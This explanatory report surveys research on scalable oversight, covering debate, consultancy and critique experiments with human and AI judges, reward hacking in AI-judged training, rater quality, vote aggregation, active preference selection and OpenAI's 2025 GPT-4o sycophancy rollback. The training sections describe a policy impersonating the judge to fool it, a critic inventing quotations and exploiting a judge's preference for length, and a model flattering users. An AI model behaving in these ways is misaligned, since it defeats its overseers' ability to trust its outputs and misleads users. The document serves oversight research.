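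A made-up example shows why this would look like successful oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 55% on average. The model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person copies the model on every question they don't know, the score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 76%. The team scores higher than either member alone, but the person has never caught a mistake on a question they couldn't already answer. If the questions were too hard for the person to know any of the answers, the team would do no better than the model.

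The transcripts give some evidence that participants were copying the model. They sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. If questioning the model had exposed its errors, longer conversations should have helped. But harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern isn't proof of copying.

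Recchia and colleagues then tested whether guidance helps people catch a model's errors. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

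Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so they could have done as well by always agreeing with it. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. One wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Better guidance might have worked, since experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions about GPT-4's wrong answers would steer a non-expert towards the truth.

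This result matters for how researchers test debate, which they usually compare with consultancy, where one AI system argues for a single answer. If they assign that answer at random, a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for its own answer, so a judge who always believed GPT-4 in this experiment would have scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight protocol had helped human judges do better than open consultancy with a leading model.

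### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

In the first debate experiments with human judges, in 2022, one or two rounds of argument between people did not help the judges answer questions about long stories. Later experiments put fewer limits on debaters. In one design, described in Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judge never sees the story, which is 5,000 to 8,000 words long. Two debaters who have read it argue for different answers and can show the judge verified quotations. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges did better with these debates than with consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate answers.

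The debaters in both experiments had evidence that the judge lacked, so debate may have helped mainly by showing the judge the right passages. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too. A 2024 Google DeepMind study led by Zachary Kenton also covered mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the questions themselves.

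Critique had more success in the same period. In 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code, helped people find bugs in programs that other models had written, but it also reported bugs that did not exist.

### A debate experiment with 507 people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tests debate on people who knew little about the subject but had no text hidden from them. It analyses verdicts from 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft.

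Each participant first stated a general belief, for example about whether reliable supersonic aircraft exist. They then chose between two more specific statements, only one of which was true. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it had only supported exploratory research and then given up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued for the two statements over three rounds. The copy defending the second statement, which was false, argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Participants then chose again. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for one statement, and participants could question it.

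| What participants saw | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| A debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

After reading a debate, 19 people changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 changed the other way. This improvement was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests). With consultancy, 16 people changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy also raised people's confidence the most without making them more accurate overall, which is a problem for anyone relying on their verdicts.

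The 16-point gain from debate is encouraging but less impressive than it sounds. The final score of 57.6% came from 92 people and has a margin of error of about 10 points, so they may have ended up no better than chance. They also started well below chance, because participants with a false general belief were right only 20% of the time. Debate raised that to 44%, while participants with a true general belief went from 62% to 70%. The consultancy group had fewer people with false beliefs and started at about 50%, so it had less room for this kind of improvement.

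If debate changes what people believe about a topic, they should also do better on other questions about it. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking some participants about a different claim after the debate, such as whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight. These participants scored 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance (*p* = 1.0 after correction). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, based on how close this score is to the 57.6% on the original claims. But the experiment can't establish this, because the true difference between the two could plausibly be 13 to 15 points in either direction.

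People who were more confident after a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. Counting both those who judged alone and those who later joined a group discussion, 61.3% were right after the debate. Among the 28% of verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right. Developers could train only on these confident verdicts, but they would discard most of the judgements they had paid for, and a quarter of those they kept would still be wrong.

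### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also looked at whether several judges do better than one. After the experiment, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave an accuracy of 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest in the study.

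Most of that improvement came from the debate. Across the three experiments that supplied the votes, about 59% of individuals were right after reading the debate. If three people each have an independent 59% chance of being right, their majority is right 63% of the time, close to the observed rate. If each has a 41% chance, the majority is right only 37% of the time. Voting amplifies whichever way individuals lean, so the debate must first lead most of them to the right answer. Weighting votes by confidence corrected only two more of the 72 groups, too few to show that it helps.

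Group discussion did not make human judges more accurate. When 127 people read debates and then discussed them in small groups, 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Discussion could make model judges less accurate. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each instructed to hold a true or a false general belief, were right by majority in 49.0% of cases after the debate. When they had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell to 44.0%. For panels in which two of the three judges held the true belief, it fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Judges in the minority often gave in, and in panels that did not have to agree, they abandoned right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones.

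Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved during discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so it is unclear whether the models or the personas made the difference. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly improve any of the methods.

### When debate helps a model judge

For an AI rater to replace people in training, debate has to help models too. The October experiment had mixed results. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not quite statistically significant, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title is a little too sweeping, because some models with assigned beliefs also improved, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 50.3% to 60.1%.

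Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The judge models probably knew most of the relevant facts from training, so the debates gave them little new information and could still lead them to abandon a right answer.

Elasky and colleagues had already proposed a more specific explanation in May 2026. They had weaker models judge whether a stronger model's solution to a coding or logic problem was correct. In the debate condition, a critic first stated whether it agreed with the solution and argued for its view. Because the critic could agree, and the comparison condition was open consultancy, neither condition forced a model to defend an answer it judged incorrect.

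The researchers measured performance with macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores for recognizing correct solutions and for recognizing incorrect ones, so a judge who approved everything would score badly. They also read sampled transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
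|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic might give an input on which a program fails. A good judge works through the program with that input instead of merely reporting that the critic disagrees, as a poor judge does. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic to listen to.

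The gains came mostly from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is valuable for training, because training makes the mistakes that a judge approves more common.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A developer could therefore ask for only one independent critique and get nearly all the benefit, at least for labelling answers. The exact sizes of the gains are uncertain, because a simpler judge prompt halved the gain for the first Qwen pairing to 7.3 points. Five pairings are also too few to separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of the models' general ability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics problems in a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and concluded that debate helps once the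 judge is above a certain level of ability.

### Letting the models settle their disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether a judge who can't follow a debate does better when the debaters try to agree. Two models first answered a question independently. Over up to five turns, they looked for the point on which their disagreement depended, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then read the exchange and gave a verdict. In the debate condition, neither model could change its answer.

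The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at first. Judges were right 62.1% of the time after this collaborative procedure, 57.0% when the two models made their cases separately without seeing each other's arguments, and 49.2% after debate.

The judge contributed very little to the collaborative procedure. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions in each set, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The judge almost never objected when the models agreed on a wrong answer. The better model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own, so a judge who knew which model that was could have done slightly better by ignoring the discussion and accepting that model's answers.

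This makes the procedure a reasonable way to get answers from honest models, and Jiang and colleagues explicitly assume that the models are mostly reliable. It would be a poor way to supervise models that might share a blind spot or mislead the judge. They also found that the advantage over debate disappeared with stronger judges, which fits the idea that a judge needs a certain level of ability to make use of an argument. The 62.1% here is not comparable to the 57.6% among Carro and colleagues' human judges, because the questions and judges differed.

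### Training a model with debate

Early work on training debaters mainly tested whether this training made judges more accurate. A 2023 attempt found no significant improvement. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a significant improvement after training a model on debates against copies of itself.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether debate could reduce reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge supplies the reward. The policy was a model roughly in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge stayed frozen, so it could not adapt if the policy learned to mislead it. The task was competition mathematics, which let the researchers check the judge's verdicts against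 the correct answers.

They trained the policy in three ways:

- Without debate, the policy wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct.
- With debate, the policy played two roles. As Alice, it wrote a solution. As Bob, it criticized that solution, and the judge read both before deciding.
- With checked answers, a program compared the final answer with the correct one, and no judge took part. This shows roughly how well the policy could do with a perfect reward.

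The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received the remaining 0.25. Bob therefore gained whenever he persuaded the judge that a solution was wrong, whether or not it was.

Without debate, the policy soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell, the same over-optimization seen with reward models. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak.

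The peaks on new problems were 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with checked answers. Using the unrounded figures, debate closed this share of the gap between the judge's reward and the perfect one:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

This is the "45% performance gap recovered" in the paper's abstract. The percentage sounds large because the whole gap is less than five points. It matters more that accuracy held up as training continued, because developers without correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop.

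The researchers also made the judge weaker by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The policy without debate then learned to fool it even faster. Adding Bob helped, and letting Alice reply to Bob helped more, bringing the policy close to the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and a single critique. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from extra turns, but they tested models that had not been trained against the judge.

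In another test, the researchers prompted Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice's accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. This is an easy test of whether debate can correct a model with bad aims, because an instruction in a prompt is probably much easier to train away than a goal the model has learned.

Debate training took longer to reach peak performance because it needed a learning rate four times lower to stay stable, and only half of each batch taught the policy to solve problems. Two less demanding alternatives, asking the judge to compare two solutions and making Alice write numbered steps, did worse than the ordinary judge.

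### When the critic exploits the judge

In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critiques from Bob, the critic, grew much longer and began to win on almost every problem. The judge tended to believe longer critiques, so Bob could win without finding an error. Kenton and colleagues therefore instructed the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward if it went over. This kept Bob from dominating the game, but the limit could also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. The researchers expect critics to learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

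Even with the limit, Bob did not become an honest critic. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions but earned no reward for it, and by late in training he rarely did so. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Against the weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution and wrote in capital letters. Debate still improved Alice's answers here.

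Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment from earlier in 2026, in which Wells and colleagues found more serious exploitation. The accuracy of the proposed solutions rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. In debates with a second round, the critic sometimes agreed with a solution at first and then attacked it in the final turn, when nobody could reply.

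Solutions can improve while the judge gets worse. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. Being correct still doubles the expected reward, so training still favors solving the problem. If the critic became equally persuasive against both kinds of solution, the reward would no longer favor correct ones. Even if solutions are improving, then, the reward may not remain useful.

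The two experiments also had different setups. According to Kenton and colleagues, the policy that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems, so Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning to make the task harder. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and limited the length of critiques. Any of these differences could explain why the judge held up better.

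The quality of the judge may matter most. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026), Wang trained two small models (the policies) on school mathematics problems with frozen judges and no critic. In all 11 combinations of policy and judge where Wang tracked the acceptance rate, the judge accepted more answers as training went on. None of the 12 combinations in the main experiment gained more than four percentage points in accuracy on new problems. In one, the judge went from accepting 68% of the policy's answers to accepting nearly all of them, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 9%.

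The wrong answers could look ordinary. The strongest of the main judges accepted one in which the policy calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. The size of a judge's lead over the policy was a less reliable predictor. In one comparison that Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead took about 26 training steps to reach the point of accepting half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected, while the other took about 90. Twelve combinations are too few to separate the effect of a judge's ability from that of its lead, and the policies were tiny by current standards. But most of these judges were larger than the policies, so training can exploit a judge even when the judge is not the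 weaker model.

More elaborate protocols can also fail in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models to play prover-estimator debate. They chose rewards to match the theory but still report misaligned incentives.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

These experiments count a verdict as correct if it matches the known answer, whatever the judge's reasons. A judge could reject the warfarin answer for its bad formatting and still be scored as correct. Training on that verdict would teach the assistant to improve its formatting and keep the ibuprofen sentence.

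Noticing that a solution is wrong is also easier than identifying the error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, coding and Lojban in which experts had marked the errors. Some models recognized flawed science solutions about equally well but differed considerably in how often they identified the actual error.

The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right conclusion for a bad reason, such as one that correctly claims a program fails but blames a bug it does not have. The best model explained what was wrong with such arguments 40% of the time, compared with 26% for human experts. Disagreement about how to describe a fault probably explains some of the experts' low score, but the result still suggests that judges who agree with a conclusion may not examine the argument for it closely.

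When only the final verdict is scored, a judge who doesn't evaluate the solutions can also appear accurate. Suppose a critic objects to every solution and the judge always agrees. If 80% of the solutions are wrong at the start of training, the judge is right 80% of the time and appears accurate. If training then reduces the share of wrong solutions to 20%, the same judge is right 20% of the time.

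Judging only the final answer, as Kenton and colleagues did, also means that a true criticism may not be a reason to reject the answer. If Bob pointed out the two wrong multiplications behind the correct weekly warfarin total, the judge should still accept the total. To know this, the judge would have to work out the total independently, which loses much of the benefit of having a critic point to a single error.

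When a patient is about to read an answer, correctly rejecting it is enough to block dangerous advice, even if the judge's reason is wrong. But a correct verdict isn't enough to train a policy, which learns from whatever the judge is actually responding to, or to show that the method would work on harder questions. A stricter experiment would count a rejection as a success only if the judge also named the flaw that experts had marked.

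## Collecting judgements from many people

In the experiments on assisted judges, the researchers knew the right answers and could score every verdict. A company that collects judgements for training usually doesn't have those answers, and it has to decide whom to ask, what to tell them, how many people should see each item and whom to believe when they disagree.

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They found that teams often treat agreement between raters as their main sign of quality, although raters can agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way. They also distinguished five sources of bad labels, which this table lists with illustrative examples and remedies.

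| Source | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A rater clicks the wrong button | More ratings |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't say whether a missing warning makes an answer inaccurate | Clearer instructions |
| Impossibility | The right advice depends on a dose that the rater cannot see | More information, or permission to skip |
| Subjectivity | Raters differ over how blunt a warning should be | Keeping every rating |
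| Rater identity | Pharmacists and patients differ over what counts as clear | Choosing raters deliberately and recording who they are |

### Who rates and what they are told

Companies can hire crowdworkers, who do short tasks online and need no special knowledge, or pay more for experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured how much this choice changes the labels, using a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Even on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

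The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all the pairs, so hiring experts did not produce one shared opinion. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) also found low agreement among experts who rated the quality of arguments, though they agreed with each other more than members of other groups did.

These differences can cancel out in averages. Ranking the dataset's six models by win rate gave the same order with either group's labels, but Jha estimates that with ten models, changing the raters would alter the order 86% of the time. A reward model learns from individual labels, so the differences probably affect it more than they affect rankings, though Jha did not test this.

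Instructions can define quality closely or leave it to the rater. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves in its 2022 work and, unlike OpenAI, did not filter them by agreement. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports agreement of 76% for OpenAI's screened raters and 63% for Anthropic's.

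Raters can be fairly accurate and still produce the lower figure. If two raters are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right on 56% of two-way choices and both wrong on 6%, so they agree on about 63%. To agree on 76%, they would each have to be right 86% of the time. Both calculations assume independent errors, but a company that selects raters for agreement may be selecting people who make the same mistakes.

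### Comparing, scoring or writing criteria

Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that a comparison provides at most one bit of information. Comparisons can also be slow. In a small session described in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), raters looking for sentences hostile to autistic people took twice as long to compare two sentences as to place one on a scale.

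Scores are quicker to give than comparisons, but people use scales inconsistently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who gave the same exchange three different scores: 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. Comparisons avoid part of this problem because the rater sees both answers together and doesn't have to remember how they used the scale before.

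Writing a rubric for a prompt can take an expert several hours. It may still be the cheapest option per judgement, because a model can then apply the rubric to every answer the policy gives to that prompt during training.

### Checking the raters

Many projects test raters before hiring them and include questions with known answers to check that they are paying attention. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a study of hate speech in German TikTok comments that recruited eight people and kept the six who qualified. Any two of them agreed on 56–69% of comments about contested topics and on more than 90% of clear-cut ones. A company could therefore improve its agreement figures by choosing easier items. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs of chatbot answers, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the pairs were.

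Another check is to give the same rater an item twice, perhaps with different wording. Ghafouri and colleagues made this check using existing data in which 100 people had scored how harmful requests were. When the same person scored two requests that meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version.

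The less consistent raters gave lower harm scores, so their inconsistencies did not cancel out. Removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ordinary screening would probably not have caught these raters, because inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and demographic or psychological traits hardly predicted it.

Removing inconsistent raters doesn't establish that the remaining raters were right. A person who scores nearly every request at 100 will look very consistent, which may account for some of the link between consistency and high harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters improves a reward model. Repeating items also doesn't reveal a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the company meant "informative".

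### What a majority vote adds

The case for asking several people is the Condorcet jury theorem. As *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) states it, if each of *M* independent voters is right with probability *p* above one half, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(*M*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*M* − *k*), summed over every *k* that makes a majority

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *M* voters. This probability approaches 1 as voters join. For five raters who are each right 75% of the time, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

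10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ = 0.264 + 0.396 + 0.237 = 0.90

If raters are each right 75% of the time and make errors independently, a majority vote would be right 84% of the time with three raters and 93% with seven. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right about 75% of the time, but their majority vote was right only 80.6% of the time.

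Two made-up campaigns show how this could happen. In the first, half the items are easy and half are difficult, but raters are more likely to be right than wrong on every item. In the second, one item in five contains something that most people get wrong, such as the ibuprofen sentence.

| Campaign | Chance that a rater is right | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
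| Difficult items | 95% on half of the items, 55% on the rest | 75% | 80% | 92% |
| Misleading items | 90% on four-fifths of the items, 15% on the rest | 75% | 80% | 80% |

With five raters, both campaigns give about the accuracy that Jain and colleagues observed, so we cannot tell from their result which explanation is right. The difference matters to anyone considering paying for more ratings, because extra raters slowly help on difficult items but only make the wrong answer more certain on misleading ones. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that shared causes have made voters more likely to be wrong than right.

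The same paper gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of *n* is worth when the correlation between their votes is γ:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

With γ = 0.1, five raters are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to 9.9. Adding more raters can never raise this number above 1/γ, which is 10 here. The number measures how steady the vote is, not whether it is correct.

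To separate the two explanations, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) sorted items by difficulty and simulated judges who voted independently but had the real judges' error rates at each difficulty level. If the real majority does worse than the simulated one, difficulty cannot explain the whole shortfall. The judges were AI models, but the method would work for people if enough of them rated the same items.

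Collecting more ratings per item also means covering fewer items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculated the best number of raters per item for reliable tests. When the calculation included each rater's habits across items, that number rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. A strict rater tends to be strict on every item, so a small group of raters can skew the whole evaluation.

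### Weighting votes and letting raters talk

A simple majority vote gives everyone's judgement equal weight, so it can be less accurate than the best judge alone. Suppose a pharmacist is right 90% of the time and four members of the public are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority of the five is right only 79% of the time.

The best weight for an independent rater on a two-way choice is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance that the rater is right. The weight is 2.20 for the pharmacist and 0.41 for each of the others, so the pharmacist outweighs the other four combined. Estimating *p* requires questions with known answers, or raters whose stated confidence matches how often they are right. AISI suggests giving less weight either to a rater's unsure choices or to raters whose confidence poorly predicts whether they are right. Weighting by confidence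 made almost no difference in the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues.

Discussion seems most useful when raters talk about the task. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), five political science students labelled parts of French citizens' contributions to a public consultation as statements, premises or solutions. They received €25 an hour, saw worked examples and practised on three items. After a third of the work, four of them met to discuss difficulties and the contributions they had labelled differently. Median accuracy in identifying the type of passage then rose from 63% to 77%, though the mean rose only from 64% to 66%. There was no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the gain.

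Discussing verdicts can also erase distinctions that raters made on their own. In the session on sentences about autistic people, half of the raters had individually labelled certain sentences as ableist but not specifically anti-autistic. When they labelled sentences as a group, they used only "anti-autistic" and "unrelated", which would have made their agreement look better. They also felt less confident about calling a sentence harmless in front of others.

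### Keeping disagreement in the data

For questions of value, a company may want to know how opinions differ instead of which is most popular. It then needs several raters per item, a record of who gave each rating, and options that let people express different views. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that the options are a serious problem because they can be too similar. For example, of two users who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss, one may want a religious reply and the other a secular one. If both answers they are shown are secular, their ratings cannot reveal this difference.

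Researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between replies written to reflect different values, and opinions varied widely within every country. The replies that 21 language models gave in English matched only 41% of these people's preferences. Drawing four replies from the same model did not help much, since for the average model the four included one reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four replies that represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

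Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies, so the data can show disagreement that would not be visible from a single vote.

*PLURAL* (2026) uses a cheaper method, turning answers from a values survey of 92 countries into about 500,000 artificial comparisons for 20 of them. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the models trained on this data more representative of their national values. However, no person made the comparisons, so the dataset depends on how well a model can predict what a survey answer implies about a chatbot's reply.

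Keeping every disagreement between raters also keeps inconsistent scores, such as those from one rater who gave the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. Asking raters to score some items more than once first would help show which disagreements reflect stable opinions.

### Choosing the comparisons that teach the most

Many comparisons tell a reward model what it could already have predicted. Active selection tries to avoid paying for these. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a version from Google DeepMind that works as follows:

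1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, which can form 120 pairs.
2. A hundred versions of the reward model predict how likely a rater is to prefer each answer in a pair. They share most of one network but have different final layers.
3. The algorithm sends the rater the pair on which the predictions vary the most.
4. After 64 prompts, it updates the reward model and the policy, then starts again with answers from the new policy.

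Suppose all hundred versions give answer A a 50% chance against answer B. The rater's choice is unpredictable, but it provides no evidence about which version is right, because they all make the same prediction. On another pair, half of the versions give A a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%. The average is again 50%, but now the rater's choice is evidence about which half is right. A standard measure, information gain, is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. It is 0 bits for the first pair and 0.53 bits for the second.

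With fewer than 20,000 choices, this algorithm matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. Some of the saving came from updating the policy throughout data collection, whereas ordinary RLHF collected all its choices using the starting policy. The researchers project a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

The rater in these experiments was a reward model trained on human feedback, and its choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Human raters may be less reliable, since pairs that are hard for a reward model to rank may often be hard for people too.

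Researchers also disagree about which pairs of answers to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) chose pairs in which one answer was probably much better, and trained comparable or better models with as little as a sixth of the labels, which came from an AI judge. Pairs with a large gap in quality have another advantage when the raters are human, because people are less likely to judge them wrongly.

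The best evidence from real people comes from robotics. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot identify which aspects of a task a person's earlier teaching had left unclear, ask about them, and explain to the person what to pay attention to. In simulation, choosing questions this way beat standard active selection by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a user study, the choice of questions and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and combining them improved it further.

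*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes algorithms that choose both which conversation to have rated and who should rate it. This would let a company reserve its pharmacist for questions about drugs.

### Feedback from users

Paid raters judge what the company gives them, under its instructions, while users choose whether to rate their own conversations and by what standard. There are millions of users, and they know best what they wanted, but they may rate an answer before its harm is apparent. For example, a patient who is pleased to hear that ibuprofen is safe may press thumbs-up before any bleeding starts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that training data often mixes both sources, and leaves open whether preferences collected from paid raters carry over to users.

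User ratings may have contributed to a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model try to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not measure how much the ratings contributed.

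Before OpenAI released the update, the standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

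The trial with users could not easily have exposed the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the model had learned to earn. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update. A few expert testers noticed more, but OpenAI does not report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so even in hindsight it is hard to say whether the company should have listened to them.

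OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when user trials look good, and that it would add tests for sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should catch some bad advice but may miss flattery, which can keep people satisfied for a long time.

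### From crowdworkers to professionals

Much of the paid work has moved from general crowdworkers to professionals. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains why. Training on general ratings had made chatbots good at sounding clever but not reliable enough for much real work. Programs could check code, but nothing similar existed for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies therefore began paying professionals to write detailed rubrics for good work, which a model could use to score answers.

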